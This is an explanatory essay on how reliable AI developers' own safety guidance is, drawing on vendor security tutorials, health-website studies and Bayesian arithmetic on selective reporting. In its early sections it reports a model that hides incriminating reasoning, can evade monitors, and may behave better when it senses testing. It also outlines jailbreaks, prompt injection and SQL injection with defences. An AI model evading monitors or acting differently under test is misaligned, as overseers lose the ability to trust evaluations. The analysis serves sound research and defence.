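# How Far to Trust AI Developers' Own Safety Guidance: Evidence from Vendor Security Tutorials, Health Information and Consumer Information

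## What is self-reported safety guidance, and what would make it credible?

Self-reported safety guidance is safety information about a product from the organisation that makes or sells it, such as the leaflet in a box of tablets or the warning label on a ladder. Companies that build AI models write most of what the public can read about the dangers of those models, including instructions for programmers, reports on test results, and policies on what the companies will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. They know more about their products than any outsider does, but they also earn more when readers are reassured.

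Health websites, programming tutorials, product warnings and manufacturer-funded drug trials involve the same combination of knowledge and interest, and researchers have studied them for much longer than they have studied AI developers' documents.

### A guide, a system card and a framework

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* is a how-to guide for programmers who build products on the company's Claude models. A jailbreak is a message that a user writes to get a model to break its rules. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The guide contains sample code and recommends that programmers have a small model screen incoming messages, label outside text as untrusted, keep secrets out of the model's reach, and attack their own application before launch. Programmers who read it have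 to decide which safeguards to build and when they have built enough, but the guide gives little help with the second decision. It calls Claude "inherently resilient" to these attacks but doesn't say how often they succeed, with or without the measures. The page has no date or named author, and all its links lead to other Anthropic pages.

A system card, which many developers call a model card, is a developer's report on an AI model or system at release, covering tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card opens with seven points. Four are improvements on earlier models, and one is wider monitoring. Another is that Astra has reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and has correspondingly stronger protections. The remaining point is clearly a deterioration, because Astra is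 less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to.

Cards like this are read by different groups for different reasons. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, list regulators, hospitals, schools and public agencies among those harmed by gaps in the documentation. A hospital has to decide whether to adopt a model and what to use it for, and a regulator has to decide whether to intervene. Customers read the cards too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, has a table of benchmark scores and refers readers to the system card for the methods behind them, so the card is used both to argue that the model is safe and to help sell it.

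A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published a framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the ninth version since September 2023. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A framework informs the company's decisions about whether to train or release a model, and outsiders use it to judge how far they can leave those decisions to the company.

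GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily and lawmakers then built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write their own framework, publish it and comply with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

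### Accuracy, completeness and balance

People who ask whether safety guidance is "reliable" may be asking whether it is accurate (each statement is true), complete (nothing important is missing) or balanced (benefits and harms get fair weight). Guidance can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a reader may be unable to tell.

Developers make factual errors, and they correct some of them in public. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of reasoning puzzles, when it had used a mixture of the public training and test sets. Anthropic corrected this in the change log and added that the reported scores came from other puzzles, which the model had not trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a smaller correction, to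 the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, nineteen days after releasing the model, because it had set up the test wrongly.

Completeness is harder to judge, since someone has to decide what counts as important. Anthropic's framework contains a usable standard. The company must publish regular risk reports, and it may remove sensitive material from them but must acknowledge each removal. It treats a report as "significantly redacted" if the missing material would matter so much to a reasonable outside safety researcher that someone with only the public version could not tell whether to agree with the conclusions. The company's own officers, its board or the trust make that judgement, although at least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can object. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published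 in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions. The standard is a good one, but it applies only to acknowledged removals, so it does not cover a test that a developer ran and never mentioned.

Selective reporting means publishing only some results or changes, so that the statements are true but give a misleading overall impression. Checking the accuracy of each statement cannot reveal what was left out.

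Spin is wording that makes results look better than the data support, even if every number is reported and correct. Real cases are seldom clear-cut. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its framework, including an October 2024 review of where the company had fallen short. Anthropic frankly admits there that it finished one round of evaluations three days late. It adds that the delay resulted in "higher-quality evaluations", and that the new policy lengthens the interval between rounds from three months to six. It offers no measure of the quality, and it also lists among its shortcomings that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Whether the claim of higher quality is spin depends on evidence that Anthropic did not give there.

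Companies can also write against their own interest. On a page about AI agents that open web links, OpenAI says its safeguard does not guarantee, among other things, that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. This is much more useful to a programmer than a phrase like "inherently resilient" because the programmer can act on it.

Few readers can check any of this directly. Mamirov and colleagues write that users "lack practical means to assess completeness or accuracy". Readers rely instead on credibility markers, signs they take as evidence of reliability, such as a named author, a date, references or a seal. An older version of the how-to guide, Anthropic's *Mitigating jailbreaks & prompt injections*, shows how weak that evidence can be. Anthropic called Claude "far more resistant" to attack than other major models and cited a 2023 *New York Times* article. The same page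 recommends Claude 3 Haiku, which was released in 2024, so the article cannot have covered the models that readers were about to use. In another old version, Anthropic made the same comparison without a citation and credited its training methods. The current guide makes no comparison with rivals. It has fewer markers than the version that cited the newspaper, but it is arguably more careful.

### Why a missing result can matter more than a wrong one

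In a simple example, a product is either safe or unsafe, and a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. A safe product passes each of five tests with probability 0.95, an unsafe product passes each with probability 0.5, and the result of one test has no effect on the others.

The reader starts with odds of 1 to 1, meaning the product is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the published evidence if the product is safe divided by the chance of seeing it if the product is unsafe. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the maker publishes all five results and all are passes, the ratio is 1.9⁵, or about 25. The odds are then 25 to 1, which is a probability of about 96% that the product is safe.

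Now suppose the maker runs the same five tests but publishes only one result, chosen from the tests the product passed. A reader who knows there were five tests learns only that the product passed at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.05⁵, or almost exactly 1, for a safe product and 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, for an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so the published result, though true, raises the reader's belief that the product is safe only from 50% to 51%.

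The same arithmetic covers some other cases:

| What the maker publishes | What the reader believes about the testing | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passes | There were five tests | 24.8 | 96% |
| Four passes and one failure | There were five tests | 1.3 | 57% |
| Four passes, leaving out the failure | There were only four tests | 13.0 | 93% |
| One pass picked from five tests | There were five tests | 1.03 | 51% |
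| One pass picked from five tests | There was only one test | 1.9 | 66% |
| Five passes, from a maker who records one result in twenty wrongly, at random | There were five tests, with that error rate | 19.4 | 95% |

Leaving out a single failure does the most damage. A reader who should be 57% confident ends up 93% confident, even though every published result is correct. Random mistakes in one result out of twenty matter much less, lowering justified confidence only from 96% to 95%. Accuracy still matters, especially when the errors all lean one way. If the maker recorded every failure as a pass, five reported passes would provide no evidence.

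The example overstates what real testing can show because it treats the five tests as independent, while AI evaluations can share a weakness. For instance, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges for Astra's alignment results. If the five tests always pass or fail together, they provide no more evidence than one test, and five passes leave the reader only 66% confident. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limits like these, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Checking the individual figures would not have led to this addition, because it concerns how much the results can prove.

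To be credible, a self-report mostly needs to describe the testing as a whole, including how many tests the maker ran, which ones it planned beforehand, and what happened to those it did not report. Economists add that a buyer who knows the seller is withholding results should assume those results are bad. Without this information, the reader needs a reviewer who has no stake in the outcome and has seen everything. Anthropic's framework describes such a reviewer as an expert body with no financial interest in the company, whose survival does not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar firms. But the company commits to a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and also covers models capable of automating AI research. Otherwise, a review happens only if the trust requests one or the company chooses to have one.

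### What to expect from AI developers

Researchers in other fields compare groups because nobody can directly observe whether a product is "safe" in the way the example assumes. They might count how many of the studies a company paid for favour its product, then do the same for studies it did not pay for. They usually express the difference as one of two ratios.

A risk ratio is how many times as often an outcome occurs in one group as in another, so 1 means no difference. If 40 of 100 company-funded studies favour the product and 20 of 100 other studies do, the risk ratio is 2. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. In this example the odds are 40/60 and 20/80, so the odds ratio is 2.67. The two measures are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, but when it is common, a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect. If the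 counts were 80 and 60 instead of 40 and 20, the odds ratio would still be 2.67, but the risk ratio would be only 1.33.

A risk ratio also depends on which outcome the writer counts. OpenAI reports Astra's success rate against indirect prompt injection as 99.79%, up from 96.23%. A writer could accurately call this a small improvement, because the share of attacks that failed rose by a factor of 1.04, or a large one, because the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, making them about eighteen times rarer.

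A reasonable starting assumption is that a finding from another field applies to AI developers if its cause does, unless evidence shows otherwise. AI developers choose which results to publish, they benefit financially from making a good impression, and most readers cannot see the unpublished results. Where those conditions produced a bias in the seller's favour in medicine or consumer goods, we should expect the same bias in AI, unless something specific to AI counteracts it.

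That expectation could be wrong, and people can test it. Outside testers could repeat a developer's evaluations and find its published figures too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. A lawsuit or leak could reveal unpublished tests whose results look no worse than the published ones. A company could tighten as many commitments as it loosens in successive versions of its framework, and be equally open about both. Researchers could also show readers a complete system card and one with the failures removed, and see whether they trust the complete one more.

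## How good are security tutorials written by vendors?

Programmers often use free online tutorials to learn how to protect a website, and companies that sell related products or services write most of the ones they find. Chembakottu and Robillard (2026) examined 132 of these tutorials in *A Survey of Web Application Security Tutorials*, and vendors had written 97 of them. The researchers recorded what the tutorials contain but did not test the advice, so evidence on whether it is right has to come from other studies.

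### What 132 tutorials contain

Chembakottu and Robillard ran 21 searches on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does little to personalise its results, using phrases such as "web application security checklist" and "how to secure a web application". Together, the first 50 results from each search contained 872 distinct addresses. They added up each page's rank over all 21 searches, counting 51 for any search where it did not appear in the first 50, and kept the 200 pages with the lowest totals. They then removed videos, courses, sales pages and anything else that was not a tutorial, which left 132 tutorials.

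This scoring favours general pages. A page that comes first in one search but does not appear in the other 20 scores 1 + 20 × 51 = 1,021. A page that comes 40th in every search scores 840, and the lower score counts as more visible. A practical page about cookie settings in one programming framework, for example, had little chance of entering the sample. The sample therefore probably makes practical help look scarcer than it is for a programmer with a specific question.

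Even so, 106 of the tutorials (80%) had no code at all. Another 20 had a short snippet, three had pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), and only three had a complete example that a reader could run. Just over half mentioned OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, but most of those gave only its name. About a fifth linked directly to an authoritative source such as OWASP's own site. Advertisements appeared in 108 tutorials (82%), and vendors' pages were especially likely to have them.

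Vendor tutorials averaged 2,800 words and the others 3,700, but a few very long pages can skew such averages, and statistical tests found no consistent difference. Vendors wrote more overviews and lists of best practices, while other authors wrote more step-by-step guides. The article gives no separate figures for code in the two groups. But even if all 35 non-vendor tutorials lacked code, the totals imply that at least 71 of the 97 vendor tutorials (73%) lacked it too. The other tutorials may have lacked code just as often. Pages with code carried advertisements less often, which weakly suggests that vendors were more likely to leave code out.

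Chembakottu and Robillard recommend that programmers look for code and for direct links to official sources. Code is useful, for example, when a tutorial explains how to prevent an attack called SQL injection. Many websites build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment that includes the condition 1=1, which is always true, the database may treat every record as a match and return them all. Many tutorials tell programmers to "validate user input", which is sound advice but hard to act on. A useful tutorial includes a sample parameterised query, which makes the database treat the visitor's text purely as data. Links let the reader check the advice against a source that the tutorial's author does not control.

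But the researchers did not check whether the code was correct or would run, or whether the writers had understood the sources they linked to. The two signals identify concrete pages, which can still be wrong. Researchers studying health websites have gone further and compared similar credibility markers with the accuracy of the text.

### Flawed code and where it ends up

In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) tested tutorials for correctness. They searched Google for six ordinary web programming queries, such as "php search form", and reviewed the top five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained code with a security hole. Six were open to SQL injection, and the other three let an attacker plant hostile scripts in a page other people would view.

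Unruh and colleagues then looked for the same mistakes in real software. They turned each flawed snippet into a template that kept the order of operations and the path of the data but ignored the names. Programmers usually rename things when they copy code, so a plain text search would miss most copies. The researchers ran the templates over 64,415 projects written in PHP, a common language for websites, and got 820 matches. They checked these by hand and found 117 real vulnerabilities, eight of which were replicas of code from a single tutorial on Google's first page of results.

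The eight replicas of tutorial code are good evidence of copying, though all eight were in obscure projects that hardly anyone had bookmarked. The other 109 cases are weaker evidence, since programmers can pick up the same bad habit in many places. Unruh and colleagues did not record who wrote the flawed tutorials, so their results are not evidence against vendors in particular. Because the flaws were in the tutorials' code, the results are a reason not to treat the inclusion of code as a sign of a good tutorial.

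A high search ranking is no better a sign of quality. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure examples of cryptographic code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reached Google's top results, and that people clicked on them more often than on secure ones. An earlier study of Android apps, *Stack overflow considered harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017), found that 97.9% of the apps with security code copied from Stack Overflow had at least one insecure snippet.

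### When the vendor made the product

Most Stack Overflow contributors have nothing to sell, but that doesn't guarantee good advice. Knowledge matters as well, and a vendor may know more than anyone about its own product. Google, for instance, designed Android and knows that one command for dialling a phone number needs a special permission while a very similar one does not. It can also document a change before outsiders notice it. And it has a reason to give good security advice, since insecure apps make Android look bad.

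*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes, Fahl and colleagues, 2016) tested the value of that knowledge in a laboratory. The researchers gave 54 people, most of them students, four programming tasks on an Android app, such as storing a user's password. One group could use only Google's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, a third only two books from outside publishers, and the last anything it liked. The instructions did not mention security, and the researchers had checked beforehand that each source contained a secure answer to every task. The counts below come from a magazine article that Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) wrote about the experiment.

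| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |

People using Google's official documentation had the highest share of secure solutions among those that worked, and people using Stack Overflow had the lowest, a statistically significant difference. But the two groups were about the same size and produced the same number of secure, working solutions. The documentation group produced far fewer insecure ones, partly because they solved only 40% of their tasks, against 67% for the Stack Overflow group. Many of those who failed could explain what a secure solution required, and some even sketched it, but they couldn't turn it into code.

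Programmers who get stuck at work will usually look for help elsewhere. The free-choice group spent most of their time in the official documentation, but often pasted code from Stack Overflow as the deadline approached. Acar and colleagues judged their results to be closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Of the 20 relevant Stack Overflow discussions with ready-made code, ten had only insecure code, and only three of those ten included any warning about it. So when a vendor's guide is accurate but hard to use, readers may end up following a worse one.

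Readers of the books produced 27 secure, working solutions, compared with 18 in each of two other groups. The experiment is often a good argument for preferring a vendor's documentation to a forum, but it gives no reason to prefer that documentation to an edited book by a knowledgeable outsider. The experiment was also small and included only two books.

It may matter a great deal whether a vendor made the product it is writing about. Acar, Stransky and colleagues surveyed 19 security guides for programmers in *Developers Need Support, Too* (2017). They found ready-to-use code in three of the five guides by platform makers (two from Microsoft and one from Google), none of the four by other companies, and two of the ten from universities, public bodies and non-profits. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest a real difference between platform makers and other vendors. Still, one of the Microsoft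 guides dated from 2003 and was obsolete, and only six of the 19 guides cited any outside source.

### Which threats companies write about

A vendor chooses what its guides cover, even if every sentence in them is correct. The best evidence of how commercial interest affects that choice comes from threat reports, in which security companies describe hacking campaigns they have investigated. These free reports advertise the companies' paid services. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, argued that companies therefore prefer to write about attacks on governments and large firms, which can afford protection, rather than attacks on campaigners, journalists and charities, who mostly can't.

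To test this, they collected 629 company reports and 71 from independent research centres, published from 2009 to 2018. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Eight traced the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Meanwhile, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found signs of such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

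A low count doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks target civil society. The independent reports can't be used to estimate it because the centres that write them seek out attacks on civil society, as the three researchers acknowledge. One of the three, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab.

Their case study of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, avoids part of this problem because investigators had counted some of the group's targets. The security company SecureWorks found that civil society made up 36% of the targets in one campaign, and Citizen Lab found 21% in another. Yet of 57 company reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Shares of targets and shares of reports aren't directly comparable, but if a fifth or a third of the targets are activists and reporters, one would expect more than a quarter of the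 reports to mention them.

A smaller but more specific case is a report by the security company Trend Micro on a group that had attacked Tibetan activists. The technical list at the end includes a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name. The main text does not discuss what the domain implies, and describes the group as interested in government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industry. Even if the main text is entirely accurate, a Tibetan organisation could read it and conclude that the group is not a threat to them.

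Some of this has an innocent explanation. Security companies see their customers' networks, so they naturally know most about attacks on customers. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist quoted by the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, defended companies that stick to what they know and said that publicly funded bodies should fill the gap. Maschmeyer and colleagues also don't accuse the companies of hiding anything, and describe the failures as ones of "omission rather than commission", which seems fair. But readers who rely on these reports get the same skewed picture whether the cause is marketing or a limited view.

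The same thing could easily happen in tutorials, since a company that sells a tool for finding one kind of flaw has an incentive to write about that kind of flaw. Chembakottu and Robillard did not compare the tutorials' topics with their vendors' products, so this is only a plausible guess.

### Too much advice, from everyone

Choosing what to leave out can also help the reader, and vendors are no worse at this than anyone else. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) gathered 1,264 documents on online safety for ordinary users in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*. Of these, 229 were advertisements and 421 had no actionable advice. The remaining 614 recommended 374 different behaviours, from using unique passwords to covering the camera.

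Redmiles and colleagues asked 41 security professionals to rate these behaviours. The professionals thought 89% of them were effective and, between them, placed 118 among the top five things a user should do. That number may be inflated because no expert saw the complete list, but even a much smaller number of priorities would be useless to someone with limited time. Ordinary users did no better, and put 146 behaviours in their top three.

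The US government, which does not sell antivirus software, gave 205 separate pieces of advice, more than any other source. But security companies' documents were among the easiest to understand. The researchers used a standard comprehension test in which readers fill in words removed from a document. Security companies were one of only seven kinds of source, out of 30, for which readers filled in more than half the words correctly on average. Documents from Google, Apple and Facebook fell short of that. Redmiles and colleagues suspect that companies selling security to the public have to write clearly to stay in business.

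The 89% measures what experts believe rather than how accurate the advice is, and many of them were out of date on at least one point. Everyone who rated the advice to keep a password unless someone has compromised it called it harmful, although the US standards body NIST had by then adopted that advice.

Sellers have a strong presence among the pages that consumers find. Turner, Nurse and Li (2021), in *When Googling it doesn't work*, searched for advice on securing smart televisions, speakers and similar devices, and found 427 relevant pages from 234 organisations. More than half of the organisations were news or opinion sites. Nine belonged to governments and nine sold antivirus software. Other security firms supplied another 21 pages. Pages from organisations that aren't sellers can also nudge readers towards buying something. Turner and colleagues cite Ready.gov, a US government site,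 which told people to use a password manager, antivirus software and a VPN, a service that encrypts an internet connection.

Lists of security advice keep growing, apparently because the people who write them add advice but rarely remove any, whoever pays them. *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?* (Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people who write security advice, mostly freelancers and university staff. Sixteen said they updated their advice after a new incident or trend. When asked what they had decided to leave out, most had little to say, and only four mentioned removing advice on obsolete technology. The researchers had suspected that lawyers were padding the advice to protect their organisations from liability, but lawyers were regularly involved in only a third of cases, so the researchers concluded that this could not explain the problem. Seven writers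 worked with marketing or communications staff, mainly to make the text readable.

### AI developers' how-to guides

An AI developer writing about its own model is in a similar position to Google writing about Android. Anthropic's guide to jailbreaks and prompt injection is one example, though one guide can't show what is typical.

Anthropic's guide does better on code than most of the tutorials in the 2026 survey. Its sample code for screening messages with a small model includes settings that restrict the answer to a fixed format. In the Chinese edition, *缓解越狱和提示注入*, the company also warns of something only the maker would be likely to know, which is that the small model has its own safety filters and may refuse the screening request. The programmer should treat a refusal as a verdict that the message is harmful. Someone who didn't know this might write a program that lets the message through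 when it gets neither a yes nor a no. The guide does worse on links to outside standards, as it has none.

The guide has also become more complete. In an older version, Anthropic defined both jailbreaks and prompt injections as things that "users" do with crafted prompts. In the current version, Anthropic treats indirect prompt injection, where the user is innocent, as a separate threat. A programmer who relied on the older definition might have screened every message from customers without thinking to screen the emails in their inboxes. Without dates, a reader can't easily tell which version is current.

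Commercial interest may have influenced some of the recommendations, but this is hard to tell from the text. Anthropic is paid for each message that a programmer screens with a small Claude model. But the screening may well be worth the money, and Anthropic earns nothing from its advice to keep secrets out of the model's reach. It also presents the steps as protection "particularly" against uses that break its own terms and policies. Those rules overlap with what a programmer wants to prevent, but a shop worried about its customer records has other priorities too.

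Outsiders could settle some of this by building a simple application exactly as a guide instructs, attacking it, and counting how many attacks succeed with and without each measure. This experiment would test correctness, which Chembakottu and Robillard left out, and show which measures to build first.

The guide's main omission is an estimate of the remaining risk. On a research page about its defences against jailbreaks, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, there were "still no fully robust deep-learning models in production". This is consistent with the guide's claim of resilience, because a model can resist most attacks and still fail against some, but a programmer following the guide may never see that statement. A number would be even more useful, such as the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI reported for indirect prompt injections against Astra. A programmer could use it to decide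 whether the model should be able to send a payment without asking anyone.

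## Is health information from commercial sources less accurate, and can readers tell?

Health websites are a better test than security tutorials of whether sellers give worse advice, because specialists have agreed on and published treatment guidelines. Researchers can compare a page's recommendations with those guidelines, then see whether clinics do worse than charities or governments.

In 2002, Eysenbach and colleagues pooled 79 studies in which experts had graded health information on 5,941 websites and 1,329 single pages. Fifty-five studies (70%) concluded that quality was a problem, 17 were neutral and seven were positive, and the positive ones tended to have weaker methods. But the studies used 86 different criteria, and Digital Health reported that many of the criticisms were that a page was incomplete or had failed to disclose something, which doesn't make it wrong. Eysenbach and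 colleagues rejected completeness as a criterion because a website may deliberately cover one topic in depth. That is reasonable for a page about diet after a heart attack, but it matters if a page recommends an operation without mentioning the risks, and a clinic that performs the operation has a reason to leave them out.

### How researchers grade a health page

In most of these studies, researchers run a search that a patient might make, keep the first few dozen results, remove duplicates and papers for professionals, and sort the rest by type of owner. They then score the pages with a standard checklist, usually with two people scoring independently, and compare the average scores for each type of owner.

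DISCERN, one of the most popular checklists, has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. The first eight are about reliability, such as whether the page is balanced and gives its sources and date. The next seven are about treatment, including how each option works, its benefits and risks, and what happens without treatment. The last is an overall rating. Totals run from 16 to 80, and researchers usually call a score below 39 poor and one above 62 excellent. Some leave out the last question, which makes the maximum 75.

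People without medical training can use DISCERN because it doesn't require them to look anything up. For the same reason, it can't show whether a page is accurate, as Ng, Nayeni and Gilotra (2021) point out in *Quality of complementary and alternative medicine information for type 2 diabetes*. A page can score well for describing the risks of a herbal remedy even if the description is wrong.

The JAMA benchmarks, named after the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, are much cruder. A page gets one point each for naming its author (authorship), giving its sources (attribution), stating who owns and sponsors it (disclosure) and showing a date (currency). A page can get all four points even if all its health information is wrong.

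The HONcode seal is a badge that the Health On the Net Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, gave to websites that accepted its code of conduct. *Thoracic Surgery Information on the Internet* lists the code's eight principles, which include stating authors' qualifications, citing sources and identifying funders. More than 8,000 sites have received the seal, according to *An objective analysis of quality and readability of online information on COVID-19*. *Evidence-based Patient Choice and Consumer health informatics in the Internet age* (2001) argued that nobody enforced the principles and that even some researchers mistook the seal for a quality rating.

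Researchers measure accuracy by checking each page against a list of statements from a medical guideline. They often give no points for a statement that is either missing or wrong, so a low "accuracy" score may just mean that the page is short.

### Clinics and hospitals that sell the treatment

*Search engines and short video apps as sources of information* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing sellers with everyone else. The researchers searched four Chinese search engines for "acute pancreatitis", a sudden inflammation of the pancreas that can be fatal, and kept 49 pages. Of the 24 commercial pages, 21 were advertisements for clinics and private hospitals. Two intensive-care doctors scored every page with DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks. They also checked how many of 22 basic points each page covered and how fully it gave 15 recommendations from American guidelines.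 The table shows the median score for each kind of owner.

| Owner | Pages | DISCERN (16–80) | Basic points (0–22) | Guideline score (0–30) | JAMA benchmarks (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 24 | 27.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| News | 12 | 54 | 14 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Academic and government | 8 | 47.5 | 13 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Other hospitals and doctors | 5 | 48 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

The commercial pages scored lowest on every measure of content but highest on the JAMA benchmarks, which check whether a page gives its author, sources, owner and date. Their lead on the benchmarks could be chance (p = 0.077), but there is no sign that they disclosed less than the other pages. At least half of them met all four benchmarks, yet half covered fewer than five of the 22 basic points. A reader who judged the pages by these benchmarks would have had no reason to avoid the commercial ones.

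The zero for guidelines mostly reflects how little information the commercial pages contained. Jiang and colleagues did find some errors, such as a page that advised antibiotics to prevent infection, which the guidelines don't routinely recommend, but they didn't identify the page's owner. A clinic's advertisement can attract patients without explaining the treatment.

Private hospitals in South Korea also sell treatment, but their pages were much better. In *Evaluation of the Quality of Information Available on the Internet*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2022) graded 96 websites about chronic ankle instability, which can follow a sprain. They scored quality out of 20, using a converted DISCERN scale, and accuracy out of 5. Private hospitals scored 14.6 for quality and 4.3 for accuracy. University hospitals scored slightly higher, at 15.4 and 4.6, but the differences weren't statistically significant.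 Commercial organisations such as device makers scored below 10 for quality and below 4 for accuracy, as did government agencies and civic groups.

Expertise probably explains more of this than commercial interest does. Doctors, including practitioners of traditional medicine, wrote all 31 private hospital pages, while people with no medical qualification wrote seven of the 18 pages from commercial organisations. Similarly, Google's Android documentation did well in the security experiment because Google is an expert on the product it sells. The hospitals' scores in the Korean study may be slightly too high, because the four raters were themselves orthopaedic surgeons and rehabilitation specialists.

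Yoon and colleagues add that academic institutions rarely publish inaccurate information but tend to leave out treatments they don't offer. If so, a patient could read an accurate page from a surgical department and not learn that another hospital treats the same problem without surgery. Security companies that write mainly about attacks on potential customers leave a similar gap.

### When "commercial" means a publisher

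Ng and colleagues graded 30 websites on alternative medicine for type 2 diabetes, and WebMD, a health information company, scored highest with 69 out of 75. In a companion study of high blood pressure, *Evaluation of the quality of online patient information* (Ng, Jomy and Vacca, 2022), WebMD tied for first among 40 websites, again with 69. Hospital systems had the two lowest scores in that study, 30 and 27.5.

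WebMD is a publisher, which may help explain results that sometimes surprise people who expect companies to do badly. It makes money when people read its pages, mainly through advertising, and has no clinic that needs patients. It may want to please its advertisers, but that interest is weaker and less direct than a clinic's interest in its own treatment. The blood pressure study also excluded online shops, the sellers of most concern, and counted only two of the 40 websites as commercial. WebMD was not one of the two because the study classed it as a "health portal".

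Researchers also disagree about which websites are commercial. MedicineNet, which tied with WebMD for first place on blood pressure, was another "health portal" in that study, but *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* (Ling, de Pieri and colleagues, 2024) classed it as commercial. The two alternative-medicine studies share a lead author, yet Verywell Health, Everyday Health and Medical News Today were "health portals" in one and "news" in the other. An average for commercial websites therefore depends heavily on how researchers classify them.

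Ling and colleagues compared nine commercial and nine not-for-profit websites on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, along with two news sites. They scored accuracy out of 40 against a list of 20 points. The commercial sites averaged 15.6 and the not-for-profit ones 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the 20 sites contradicted anything on the list, and all mentioned side effects, but both kinds of site left out information that a patient would want. Nineteen sites did not mention that guidelines recommend a low to moderate dose for people who take statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Only eight fully explained that women must not take statins during pregnancy.

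In a Swedish study, how sources compared depended on the checklist used. Stern, Georgsson and Carlsson (2021), in *Quality of web-based information at the beginning of a global pandemic*, graded 76 pages about protecting oneself from COVID-19. DISCERN scores didn't differ significantly between government, health services, newspapers, pharmacies and private information companies. On the JAMA benchmarks, however, private information companies had a median of 3 out of 4, while government, health services and pharmacies each had a median of 0.

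A public agency usually loses a point because it publishes in its own name and doesn't say which employee wrote the page, but that doesn't mean its advice is bad. Government pages covered the widest range of protective measures, with a median of nine against four for newspapers. The review *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019* reports that when researchers in several countries counted errors about COVID-19, government and health-care pages were among those with few. Anthropic's guide to jailbreaks would lose at least three points, since it has no named author, date or outside sources, and losing them wouldn't show whether its advice is right.

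### Small samples and long videos

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably noise. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Professionalism vs. engagement*, scored 375 articles on the Chinese platform WeChat about systemic sclerosis, a rare disease that hardens the skin and organs. Articles from non-profits scored significantly higher than those from companies. But all the articles came from nine accounts, of which two belonged to institutions, one to a company and six to individuals. The study therefore compares two institutions with one company, however many articles it includes.

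The WeChat study also shows that articles can score poorly on DISCERN and still be rated as accurate. The articles averaged 29 out of 80 on DISCERN, which is poor, but specialists rated their accuracy at 7.8, apparently out of 10. The DISCERN scores were low largely because the articles left out information. Few described the benefits of each treatment or its effect on quality of life.

*Quality and Audience Engagement of Takotsubo Syndrome–Related Videos on TikTok* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found almost no difference in quality between videos from for-profit and non-profit organisations. Takotsubo syndrome is a sudden weakening of the heart that can look like a heart attack. The for-profit videos averaged 40.33 out of 80 on DISCERN and the non-profit videos 39.67, but there were only six for-profit videos and three non-profit ones, so one unusually good or bad video could have reversed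 the order. Videos from ordinary users clearly scored lower than those from every other group, with an average of 30.80.

Jiang and colleagues also scored pancreatitis videos, and commercial sources, which had scored worst among the web pages, scored best, with a median DISCERN score of 30 against 23 for hospitals and doctors. Again, there were only six commercial videos. They were also about three times as long, with a median of 255 seconds against 82, and a longer video has time to cover more checklist items.

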